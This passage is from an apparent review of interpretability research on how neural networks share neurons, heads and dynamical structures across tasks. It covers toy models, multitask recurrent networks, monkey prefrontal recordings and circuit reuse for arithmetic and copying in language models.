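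Opposite signs occur half the time, and there are about *n*²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared units is about

(*n*²/2) × (1/*m*) × (1/2) = *n*²/(4*m*)

The researchers tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The number of polysemantic units closely matched the formula, which gives 64 at the smallest width, a quarter of all units, and 4 at the largest. The expected number falls below one only when the network has more than 16,384 units, or 64 units per feature.

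The network in this experiment never received two features at once, so sharing a neuron did not hurt its performance. A commenter on the report predicted that much less sharing would remain if features sometimes appeared together, and the researchers agreed that this was worth testing. The penalty might preserve some sharing even then, because a feature can only move to another neuron if its weight there grows from zero, and the penalty pushes that weight back toward zero.

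Training rarely includes a penalty on the absolute sizes of activations, so this exact mechanism may be uncommon. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. The earlier report suggests that ordinary nonlinear functions might have a similar effect, because they also make individual neurons special, but it includes no test of this.

### Tasks that never meet

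Sharing causes especially little error when the tasks never apply to the same input. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ can't both be present, storing them with opposite signs causes no error, even if both are common. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never appeared together, the networks tended to store them in overlapping directions, especially opposite ones. The networks used perpendicular directions for features that always appeared together, if there was room.

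Because an arithmetic question asks for a sum or a difference, never both, a network could store the two answers in the same place, but only if it computes just the one asked for. In Quirke and colleagues' networks, first-layer heads that read only the digits contribute to both answers on every question. The two contributions would partly cancel if stored in opposite directions, so they need separate directions even though the network uses only one of them.

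The nearly perpendicular carry and borrow directions in one of those networks fit this account, but they aren't conclusive, since a layer with enough room could also use perpendicular directions for signals that never occur together. Still, reuse better explains why one head serves both addition and subtraction, since a head that already reads the two digits for one operation can serve the other with little extra computation. The fact that the two operations never occur together doesn't explain why they share a head.

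Features can also overlap because of how they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural interference. For example, a network might arrange the days of the week in a shared plane because it uses their order. The paper contrasts this with marine biology and abstract algebra, which could share dimensions because few texts discuss both.

It can be hard to tell from the directions alone whether two features point in opposite directions because their meanings are opposed or because the network was short of room. In one illustration, the features for heads and tails point in opposite directions because a coin has two opposite outcomes. But heads and tails can't both occur on one toss, so a network short of room could arrive at the same arrangement while treating them as unrelated.

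### Testing the explanations

A neuron can come to serve two purposes because the network has too few neurons, because related tasks reuse the same neuron, or by chance. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the network or the tasks.

| Cause of sharing | Wider network | More similar tasks | Different random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Sharing falls and becomes unnecessary once each feature can have its own neuron | Less pressure to share, because the tasks need fewer distinct features | A similar amount of sharing, often between features that rarely occur together |
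| Chance | Sharing halves each time the width doubles, but continues well beyond one neuron per feature | No change as long as the features remain distinct | A similar amount of sharing, but between different pairs of features |
| Reuse | Sharing continues, because an existing feature still gives a head start | More sharing | The same tasks share, though perhaps in different neurons |

These predictions are simplified. For instance, the model of chance treats all features as equally unlike one another. In a real network, two features that depend on similar inputs would be more likely to start with the same strongest neuron.

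Varying a network's width is best at separating scarcity from chance as causes of sharing when the experimenter knows how many features there are. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, each feature could have its own neuron, so scarcity would not cause any sharing, but the formula for chance predicts about 16 shared neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, but the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic was highest at one neuron per feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so if sharing declines as the model gets wider, the cause could be either scarcity or chance.

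Changing the seed is more informative in that situation, because chance should pair different features each time. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that polysemantic structure in language models is not random and carries over between models with different architectures and training. This is evidence against chance as the main cause of the sharing they measured. Scarcity could explain it, since the same features would rarely occur together in the similar text used to train different models.

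Some of the agreement between models might come from features that are related by a shared word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes neurons that respond to a word's form in all its senses. Such neurons would probably appear in many models, because the models are trained on the same words. Repeating the comparison without features that share a word would show how much agreement remains.

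## Recurrent networks and brains that perform many tasks

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so it can retain information about an input after the input has gone. Neuroscientists train such networks on tasks they also give to laboratory animals, such as looking towards the place where a spot disappeared a second ago. They then compare how the networks and the animals' brains perform these tasks.

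In Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, one network learns up to 15 tasks. It receives a stimulus, a signal that shows when to respond, and a rule signal with one input per task, which is 1 for the current task and 0 for the others. Leaving out the noise, each step changes the list of activations *h* to

0.8*h* + 0.2*f*(*Wh* + *Vu* + *b*)

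where *u* is the list of inputs, *W* and *V* are weights, *b* is a list of constants and *f* is a smooth version of the ReLU. Because only one rule input is on, the rule signal simply adds a fixed number to each unit's total, with a different list of numbers for each task. The weights between the units stay the same. The operator and the sign do a similar job in Quirke's arithmetic networks, but there the first-layer heads that read the digits do so without knowing the operation. Here the rule is present before the stimulus appears.

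### Fixed points and ring attractors

A fixed point is a pattern of activity that the update leaves unchanged. It is stable if nearby activity moves towards it and unstable if nearby activity moves away. For example, suppose a single unit with a weight of 2 on its own activation changes from *h* to tanh(2*h*) at each step, where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps values between −1 and 1. If a brief input pushes the unit to 0.1, its activation goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles at 0.96. A push to −0.1 leads to −0.96. The unit has an unstable fixed point at 0 and stable ones near 0.96 and −0.96, so its activation preserves the sign of the push after the input ends. If the weight were 0.5, the activation would fade to zero after either push.

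Two stable points can store a yes or a no, but not an angle. A network can store an angle with a ring attractor, which is a circle of fixed points. Activity that starts elsewhere moves onto the circle and stays where it lands, so its position on the circle can represent the angle.

Driscoll and colleagues found an approximate ring of this kind in a network trained only to remember the direction of a stimulus and respond in that direction after a delay. During the delay, the ring lay in directions of activation space that don't affect the output, so the network kept the memory without acting on it. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring rotated into directions that do affect the output. The researchers use the term "dynamical motif" for a set of fixed points and the movement around them that together carry out one computation.

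### Towards or away from a remembered stimulus

A network of 256 units was trained on two tasks with identical stimuli. It had to respond towards the remembered stimulus in one task and in the opposite direction in the other.

Both tasks stored the direction of the coming response as a position on the same ring. A stimulus at 30 degrees in the "towards" task and one at 210 degrees in the "away" task both require a response at 30 degrees, so both bring the activity to the same part of the ring.

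The rule signal affects the network's activity earlier, while the stimulus is on. For a given stimulus, the network has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the rule shifts the unstable point, so the activity moves to one stable point in the "towards" task and to the other in the "away" task. Once the activity is on the ring, the same mechanism can hold and release either answer.

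Rings that look alike in two tasks could still be separate structures. To check this, Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule input from one task to the other in steps of 5%, giving the network mixtures of the two rules that it had not been trained on, and located the fixed points at each step. They found a ring at every step, and it moved smoothly. If each task had its own ring, one ring should have disappeared along the way and another should have appeared.

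A smooth path between two rules is good evidence that they share a structure, but a sudden break doesn't prove that their structures are separate, because a different path might have been smooth. This test also needs inputs that stay constant for a while, so it suits memory and decision tasks better than tasks such as tracking a moving target.

### Clusters for jobs, not for tasks

The set-up comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained one network on 20 such tasks in 2019. According to Driscoll and colleagues, the units formed clusters, and removing a cluster harmed tasks that shared a computation but left other tasks intact. The network could also do some new tasks without further training when the experimenters combined rule inputs. For example, subtracting the rule for responding to a visible stimulus from the rule for responding to a remembered one leaves something like "remember". Adding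 this to the rule for responding away from a visible stimulus gives "respond away from a remembered stimulus".

Driscoll and colleagues asked why these clusters existed. In networks trained on 15 of the tasks, they divided each task into periods and grouped units whose activity varied with the stimulus during the same periods. The clusters matched functions that recur across tasks. For instance, one cluster was most active when the network produced a remembered response, and another when it had to respond immediately to a new stimulus.

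The network stored different information depending on what each task required. In two of the tasks, it had to judge whether a pair of stimuli fell in the same half of the circle. For both, it stored only the half containing the first stimulus, using the same two stable points. For tasks that required the exact angle, it used a shared ring.

Ablation, which neuroscientists usually call lesioning, shows that the network depends on these clusters. Silencing the cluster for delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Activity still travelled to almost the same place during the stimulus, but during the response the ring barely turned towards the directions that affect the output. Silencing the cluster for "away" responses had little effect on "towards" tasks. A unit in the delayed-response cluster is active in many tasks but seems to do the same job in each, so it isn't polysemantic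 by a strict definition.

Whether individual units look specialised depends on their activation function. The clusters lined up with single units only in networks whose units could not have negative activations. Networks with tanh units had similar clusters, but along combinations of units, so individual units would have looked mixed, as in the rotated cat-and-car layer. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that jobs which could interfere need perpendicular directions. When activations can't be negative and training penalises high activity, using different units provides these directions with the lowest penalty.

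Some computations were not shared between tasks. An immediate response away from a stimulus formed its own cluster of task periods, as did each of two tasks that compare exact angles. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes a similar split in 20 networks that each learned five kinds of economic choice. While the network received the rule, four of the tasks used largely the same subspace (set of directions). The fifth task required memory because it presented the options one after another, and it used a nearly perpendicular subspace.

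### Learning a task through its rule input alone

If a network can already do every part of a new task, it might need to learn only how to reuse those parts. To test this, Driscoll and colleagues left out one task, responding away from a remembered stimulus, and trained a network on the other 14. They then froze all of its weights and trained only the connections from one new rule input, which added one weight per unit. The network learned the new task quickly.

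Networks that had learned only two tasks, responding away from a visible stimulus and responding towards a remembered one, learned the new task about as fast as networks trained on all 14. Networks that had learned only "towards" tasks, or nothing, learned it much more slowly or failed.

The networks that learned slowly make the result more convincing because they show that a network can form new structures even when the weights between its units are frozen. A network trained only on "towards" tasks eventually learned the "away" task through its rule input by forming a new fixed point for the stimulus period, while it kept using the old memory ring. Learning was faster when the network already had the right structure to reuse.

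### Sharing without a shortage of units

A small network might share structures between tasks because it has too few units to keep the tasks separate. To test this, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks almost ten times as large and removed the noise, which limits how finely a network can divide its activation space. The large networks still shared fixed points between tasks.

This is some of the best evidence that networks can reuse parts even when they have units to spare. The networks had far more units than their few tasks needed, so a network trained only for accuracy could have built a separate ring for each task. Driscoll and colleagues attribute the sharing mainly to the tasks, which consist of a few recurring subtasks, and add that gradient descent might play a part. Their experiments don't separate these explanations. They also generally trained their networks with a small penalty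 on weights and activity, and a penalty on weights can favour sharing however many units there are.

Turner and Barak (2023), in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, propose how gradient descent could produce the sharing. They trained networks on pairs of tasks and gave each task its own input and output, so that the design did not force the tasks to share. When a task was idle, training ignored its output in one condition and required it to be zero in another.

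When training ignored the idle output, almost all the networks used overlapping activity for the two tasks, so a linear classifier could not identify the current task from the activity. When training required the idle output to be zero, the networks kept the tasks apart.

The single unit with the tanh function shows how this might happen. Suppose two tasks each require the network to remember whether the last input was positive or negative. Early in training, the weight is below 1 and the effect of every input fades to zero. As training on both tasks raises the weight past 1, two stable points appear, and inputs from both tasks drive the activity to one or the other. Each task's output can learn to read the memory from these points. Little error then remains to push the network to form a second pair.

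Turner and Barak followed this process in trained networks. With two to six memory tasks, the networks developed a single unstable direction, the counterpart of a weight above 1, when training ignored idle outputs. In the other conditions, the number of unstable directions grew with the number of tasks. Turner and Barak also retrained networks that had learned to keep two tasks apart, using the condition that normally leads to sharing. The tasks stayed apart, even with added noise. Sharing therefore seems to depend on the path that training takes from its starting point, as the head start of an existing feature would predict. If sharing were simply the better solution, the retrained networks might have drifted towards it.

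### Many tasks that depend on a few variables

If tasks share structures because they have subtasks in common, a network trained on many related tasks should end up representing whatever the tasks have in common. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) tested this in networks without recurrence. The stimuli varied in five variables, which can be pictured as the colour, shape and other properties of a berry. The networks received a scrambled version of these variables, in which each input unit responded only to particular combinations.

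Each task divided the stimuli into two classes with a randomly placed flat boundary in the space of the five variables. The researchers call a representation abstract if a simple readout trained on one part of that space also works on the rest. For example, a classifier trained only on round berries to separate red from blue should also work on long ones.

A network trained on one task represented little more than the answer to that task. When a network was trained on eight tasks, classifiers trained on half of the space were more than 90% correct on the other half. With nine tasks, a linear readout could also recover the values of the variables in that other half quite accurately, although the training labels had only indicated which side of a boundary each stimulus was on.

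The abstract representation depended on the tasks being related. When Johnston and Fusi cut the space into a grid and assigned each cell to a class at random, the answers to different tasks were largely unrelated, and no abstract representation formed. But a network that learned 15 related tasks kept a strongly abstract representation even when it also learned 45 of these random ones. Any number of related tasks can be solved using the same five quantities, while each random task needs something of its own. The network apparently built the part shared by the related tasks once and added smaller corrections for the random ones.

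Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a related result for systems that combine noisy observations over time. A system that gives the correct probability for every task must contain an estimate of the underlying variables, provided that there are at least as many suitably different tasks as variables. If task *i* asks whether the variables lie beyond a boundary, the correct probability of a yes is

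Φ(*d*ᵢ√*t*/*σ*)

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from the estimate to the boundary, *σ* is the size of the noise, *t* is the number of observations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose there are two variables, *σ*/√*t* is 0.1, and the tasks ask whether each variable is above zero. Probabilities of 84% and 98% then mean that the estimate is one and two noise units above zero, so the variables are about 0.1 and 0.2. Without noise, both probabilities would be 100% and the distances would be lost.

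Any system with the right answers contains the estimate, because the estimate can be calculated from those answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the system computed the variables first and used them for every task. The trained networks are more informative. In recurrent networks that learned tasks with two variables, Vafidis and colleagues found a surface of approximately stable points, a two-dimensional version of the ring, where position represented the current estimate. Individual units still responded to mixtures of the variables. So the quantities that the tasks share can be easy to read along directions in the network's activity even when most single units look polysemantic.

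### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists describe such units as having mixed selectivity, which means that a neuron encodes a combination of variables, such as what the animal sees and what it is about to do. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term for neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and switching between tasks.

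The combination can be linear or nonlinear. Suppose *a* is 1 for a red stimulus and 0 for a green one, and *b* is 1 for a round stimulus and 0 for a square one. A neuron with activity *a* + *b* mixes the two linearly. One with activity *ab* fires only when the stimulus is both red and round, so it mixes them nonlinearly.

Nonlinear mixing lets a linear readout make more classifications. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* can pick out the stimuli that are red or round but not both, and adding neurons that mix the two linearly doesn't help. With the nonlinear neuron, *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is 1 for exactly those stimuli and 0 for the others. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (2014) explains that nonlinear mixing spreads the patterns of activity over more dimensions, and that the number of classifications available to a linear readout grows exponentially with the number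 of dimensions. In monkeys performing a memory task, the activity of prefrontal neurons had this higher dimensionality.

Mixing may also protect against noise. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) shows that it can help unreliable neurons transmit information more dependably. Mixing is more common in some brain areas than in others. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports it in more neurons of the monkey prefrontal cortex than of the parietal cortex, which lies further back in the brain.

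Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity overlap but are not the same. On its original interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron responds to cats or to cars, which need not occur together. A neuron that fires only for stimuli that are both red and round could be said to represent a single feature, the conjunction. In accounts of superposition, mixing is a drawback of storing more features, whereas in accounts of mixed selectivity it is useful in itself, because it creates combinations that a later readout can use. The rotated cat and car neurons mix features linearly, which gives the readout nothing new.

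Nonlinear mixing also has a drawback. A readout that learns to separate red from green using neurons that fire only for red, round stimuli will fail on square ones. Johnston and Fusi argue that brains compromise by combining a largely abstract representation, which generalises, with some nonlinear distortion, which makes it possible to learn arbitrary new tasks.

### Monkeys that switch between tasks

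Mixed neurons alone don't show whether a brain reuses a representation in different tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) tested this in two monkeys trained on three tasks. In each task, the monkeys looked at a coloured shape and reported its category with an eye movement. The shapes ranged from resembling a bunny to resembling the letter T.

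| Task | Category | Eye movements |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | bunny or T | upper left or lower right |
| Colour, same movements | green or red | upper left or lower right |
| Colour, other movements | green or red | lower left or upper right |

The middle task requires the same colour judgement as the last task and the same movements as the first. If the brain builds tasks from reusable parts, it should build the middle task from parts it also uses for the other two.

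A classifier trained to read the colour category from activity in the prefrontal cortex during one colour task could also read it during the other. A classifier trained to read the movement during the shape task also worked in the colour task that used the same movements. On individual trials, the strength of the colour signal predicted the movement signal that followed.

The colour result may be confounded with movement. Red required a movement to the right in both tasks and green a movement to the left, so a classifier might have picked up horizontal direction rather than colour. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Tafazoli and colleagues report controls for movement, and the colour signal appeared about 60 milliseconds before the movement signal.

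The monkeys had to work out from their rewards which task was in force, so their brains had to produce their own rule signal. The researchers estimated this signal, which they call the monkey's belief about the task, from brain activity before each stimulus appeared. In one sequence, the monkeys did the shape task, then the colour task with a different set of movements, and then the colour task with the same movements as the shape task. During this final task, the accuracy of the shared colour classifier rose from 64% to 69% as the monkeys worked out which task they were doing. Accuracy for shape fell from 53% to 49%, with chance at 50%. The colour signal was stronger when the belief signal was stronger. These changes are small, but they suggest that the brain limits interference by strengthening or weakening shared representations rather than by giving each task its own.

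In three other brain areas, the colour classifiers carried over between tasks only weakly or late. They did not carry over at all in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, even though researchers could read the colour there within a single task. The movement signal was shared between tasks in every area. Separate representations avoid interference and shared ones let learning in one task help another, so a brain with both may get some of each benefit.

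In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025), animals compared tones across delays, and a subspace of activity in the medial prefrontal cortex served memory in different parts of the task. Greater overlap was associated with better performance. When the animals merely heard the tones, the same readout did not recover the tones, which suggests that the subspace is tied to the task and isn't just a response to sound.

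In both the recordings and the recurrent networks, the tasks share a category, a memory or a movement that several of them need. This doesn't show that brains share for the same reason as the networks. The large networks of Driscoll and colleagues had more units than they needed, whereas a monkey's prefrontal cortex has many other functions. The monkeys had also practised for months, which Tafazoli and colleagues had thought might lead to separate representations. These researchers suggest that frequent, unannounced switching between tasks favoured shared ones.

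The animal evidence also includes no equivalent of the network lesions. A classifier can show that a signal is present in two tasks, but not that either task depends on it. Silencing neurons would not isolate the colour signal, because the same neurons also carry shape and movement. A more precise test would be to change activity only along the shared colour direction and see whether the monkeys make errors in both colour tasks but not in the shape task.

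## Components that serve several tasks in language models

Driscoll and colleagues gave their recurrent networks a signal that identified the current task. A large language model learns mostly by predicting the next token of ordinary text, which doesn't mark where one task ends and another starts. Researchers define tasks such as "naming the recipient of a gift", and the model may do this in the same way as many other kinds of copying. To look for reuse, researchers therefore pick two tasks that a trained model can already do, find the components that each depends on, and count how many are the same.

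### Recipients and colours

The best-known comparison is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which studies two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early and fairly small model. In one, the model reads a sentence such as "Matthew and Robert went to school, and Robert gave a ring to" and has to name the recipient. In the other, it reads a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of one of them.

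The model always gave the recipient a higher score than the giver. On the colour task, it always named one of the three colours in the list but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Merullo and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible for each answer by working backwards from the output, using a form of activation patching that follows an effect along one route through the network. They found that both tasks involved three steps.

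| Step | Naming the recipient | Naming the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" appears twice | "pencil" appears in the list and the question |
| Guide the copying heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | Content gatherer heads steer them towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy a word to the output | "Matthew" | "blue" |

Merullo and colleagues call the heads in the last step mover heads because they raise the score of whatever word they attend to. In the recipient task, the model also uses a negative mover head, which lowers the score of the word it attends to, here "Robert".

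The researchers kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of the search. This gave 32 heads important to at least one task, 25 of which were important to both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover head helped only with recipients, and three content gatherer heads helped only with colours.

A mover head copies a name in one task and a colour in the other, so the tasks share an operation rather than a quantity, as with the delayed-response units in Driscoll's networks. Copying an earlier word is useful in almost any text, so the model may have learned it as a general skill that both tasks use, rather than learning it for one task and then reusing it for the other.

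### Correcting the colour task

The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. To test whether these heads could help if their attention were redirected, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

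The experimenters had to know which colours were wrong, so the model did not become better at working out the answer. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. This is weak evidence for a shared circuit, because that head lowers the score of any word it attends to.

Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads can therefore direct the mover heads' attention in both tasks, although the model uses this connection well in only one of them.

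The content gatherer heads identify which object the question is about, but they are in almost the same layers as the inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues suggest that this information may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use, which would explain why the model can't use those heads for colours. If so, a network can contain a suitable component and still be unable to reuse it because the component comes too early in the layers.

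### Do unrelated tasks share components too?

Merullo and colleagues argued that the overlap of 25 heads did not arise simply because every task uses the same heads. They pointed to a circuit for comparing numbers in a smaller GPT-2 model, which had essentially no heads in common with the recipient circuit.

Li and Subramani (2026) ran a broader test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, naming a recipient, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every component contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples.

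They then ablated each circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on every task. They did this twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units, then with single MLP neurons. The two figures in each cell below come from two methods of estimating a unit's contribution.

| Units | Typical share of one example's important units that belong to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit rather than another's |
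|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

When circuits were made up of attention heads and whole layers, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components that were in addition's circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

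In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLP layers, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One head was an attention sink, which attends mainly to the marker at the start of every text, whatever follows. Another attended mostly to the body of the prompt, especially the digits in the addition task and the names in the recipient task. The third split its attention between the marker and the prompt.

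### Why sharing a layer doesn't mean sharing a feature

Each MLP layer in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. If one task needs 200 of them and another task needs a different 200, ablating the whole layer harms both tasks, even though they share no neurons and may share no features. Two sets of 200 neurons chosen at random from the layer would share only about five on average.

The neuron-level circuits support this explanation. Circuits for unrelated tasks shared almost no neurons, but the circuits for the two sets of science questions overlapped, with 35% to 56% of the neurons in either circuit belonging to both.

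These circuits probably understate how much the tasks share, because they leave out most of the neurons that matter on any one example. A neuron that helped with 30% of the examples in each of two tasks would appear in neither circuit. The component counts are also uncertain, because the two estimation methods often disagreed. Their circuits for the same task had only 23% of their components in common, less than the 56% overlap between one method's circuits for *different* tasks.

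Li and Subramani point out that a component can appear in two circuits because the model uses the same method for both tasks or because it needs that component for every task. This weakens any argument for a common method based only on the number of shared heads. But Merullo and colleagues left MLP layers out of their count, so layers that serve every task did not inflate it. They also worked out what the shared heads do, and showed that the inhibition heads affect the mover heads as expected from the recipient circuit. Those experiments are better evidence of a common method than the overlap of 25 heads.

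### Addition and subtraction in large models

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, looked for the attention heads that LLaMA2-7B uses for arithmetic. Fewer than 5% of its 1,024 heads had a large effect on the answers. Addition and subtraction relied on almost the same important heads, though the sizes of their effects differed. Some of these heads attended to the numbers and others to the operator, and later MLP layers gradually computed the result.

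The overlap was smaller in a newer model, Llama3-8B. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that six heads were enough for addition and six for subtraction, with four heads in common. Three of the four also serve multiplication and division. One brings the first number to the position where the model answers, another the second number, and the third the operator. Each passes on information only about the token it attends to. The tasks therefore share the numbers as inputs, and the MLP layers do the calculation afterwards. The first-layer heads in Quirke's small arithmetic networks may work in the same way, though nobody has established that.

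Nikankin and colleagues then examined the neurons that do the calculation. They found that each neuron adds a little to the scores of answers that fit a simple pattern, and they found no procedure with digits and carries. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Many such neurons together give 158 the highest score. The researchers call this arrangement a bag of heuristics. Llama3-8B processes a number like 226 as a single token, and they caution that a model that processes one digit at a time might calculate differently.

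For each arithmetic operation, Nikankin and colleagues selected the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in all. For an average pair of operations, the neurons in both sets made up 54% of those in either. This means the two sets had about 2,240 neurons in common, or 70% of each set, while two random selections of this size would share about 1.5%. Nikankin and colleagues consider the overlap low and write that roughly 45% of each operation's neurons are unique to it, but in an average pair only about 30% of each operation's neurons are absent from the other set. Different arithmetic operations therefore share many neurons, unlike the mostly unrelated tasks that Li and Subramani compared.

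Addition and subtraction can share a neuron for different reasons, even though the neuron always writes along the same direction. The shared neurons include two kinds. A neuron of the first kind might favour answers between 150 and 180, and so fire for both 100 + 60 and 226 − 68. It would then represent a single quantity, the rough size of the answer. A neuron of the second kind might respond to one pattern of numbers in addition and an unrelated pattern in subtraction, which would make it a stronger case of polysemanticity.

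Dividing a model into smaller units doesn't always leave each unit with a single pattern. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention in Llama-3.1-8B into units designed to be simpler than ordinary attention heads. Some specialise in arithmetic, but each of these still selects numbers according to several unrelated patterns.

### Sums that the text only implies

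There is clearer evidence of a shared quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model that Lindsey and colleagues studied in 2025. According to a review of their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The same feature is active when the model works out the year in a citation or fills in a value in a spreadsheet.

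Predicting the year in a journal citation can require addition, even though the citation contains no plus sign. If a journal published its first volume in 1960 and one volume a year after that, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Predicting the last digit of that year requires the same fact as predicting the last digit of 36 + 59, which is that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. One feature supplies this fact for both citations and written sums, even though nothing in the training data labels them as the same task.

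Zhang and colleagues found similar reuse among attention heads. Given a sentence about a five-year war that began in 1723, LLaMA2-7B correctly continued it with 1728. After they removed the heads they had identified using explicit arithmetic questions, the model gave 1723 instead.

The same researchers identified the most important heads for a set of school maths word problems. Six of the top ten were also among the top ten for plain arithmetic. Removing these six cut accuracy by more than half on both kinds of question. The other four attended mainly to the text, and removing them reduced accuracy by 26% on the word problems but only 2% on plain arithmetic. The model therefore seems to solve word problems using its arithmetic heads together with others that help it read the question.

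The model doesn't need these arithmetic heads for every task. In the kind of comparison that Li and Subramani recommend, it answered 42.9% of a set of humanities questions correctly with its key heads intact and 42.6% without them.

### Does fine-tuning adapt old components or add new ones?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a narrower set of examples. It resembles the experiment in which Quirke and colleagues taught an addition network to subtract, but researchers know much less about which parts of a large model come to perform the new task.

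Zhang and colleagues showed that changing existing heads can be enough to improve performance. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on maths problems, changing only 32 of its 1,024 heads. Accuracy on one set of word problems rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, compared with 24.6% when they trained the whole model. Training only the 32 heads also worked better on two of the other three maths sets. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed at about 46%, while training the whole model lowered it to 40.5%.

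The researchers chose which heads would change in this experiment, so it doesn't show which components ordinary fine-tuning would have changed. In Quirke's networks, the old heads stayed almost fixed while the MLP layers and some new heads learned to subtract, which is nearly the reverse. Either kind of component may be able to adapt when the other can't. LLaMA2-7B could also already do arithmetic, so fine-tuning improved an existing ability.

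*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits at the start of fine-tuning and at ten later checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights. On most tasks, the circuit at each stage reproduced more than 80% of the model's behaviour, even though the model's accuracy changed a great deal. For a task that mixed addition and subtraction, the figure was 77.5% before fine-tuning. A high score means that a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour at that stage, but it doesn't show whether the earlier and later circuits have the same components, because two entirely different circuits could both score well.

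*TuCo* (2025) proposes a way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a particular response. The idea that fine-tuning leaves old circuits in place and adds new ones motivates the method. At each layer, the method gives the original and fine-tuned versions the same input and subtracts the original's output from the fine-tuned version's. Suppose the original layer outputs 3 and the fine-tuned layer outputs 5. The difference is 2 whether training added a component that outputs 2 or changed an old one to output 5. The measurement is useful in either case, but it isn't evidence that the additional circuits exist.

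One of the papers that *TuCo* cites as evidence that fine-tuning adds new circuits is a 2024 case study by Prakash and colleagues, but they concluded that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms. Their conclusion fits the results of Zhang and colleagues better than it fits the idea that fine-tuning adds separate circuits. However, they studied how a model keeps track of objects in a text, and fine-tuning on a skill that the model lacks altogether might work differently.

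### What a finished model can reveal about its training

Experiments on a finished model can show that two tasks depend on the same head, and sometimes that the head does the same job in both, but not which task the model learned first. The head may have served one task and then adapted to the other, as in Quirke's networks, or it may have developed for both at once. It may instead have learned something more general from text that includes neither task.

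Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can help distinguish these histories. Nikankin and colleagues examined published checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, starting at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest they had with good performance on arithmetic. The neurons that would end up doing arithmetic took on their final patterns gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final patterns accounted for an average of 79% of all the arithmetic neurons' contribution to accuracy. The researchers found no sign that this method had replaced an earlier one.

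That is good evidence of continuity from step 23,000 onwards. But the model could already do arithmetic by then, so the evidence doesn't show what these neurons did earlier, or whether the ones used for both addition and subtraction were first used for addition.

Li and Subramani followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through ten checkpoints. In the final stage of training, which used specially selected data, the model's accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on the colour questions. The circuit for naming recipients became much less important. Before this stage, ablating it removed 50% to 70% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating randomly chosen components did, but afterwards the difference was 9% to 13%.

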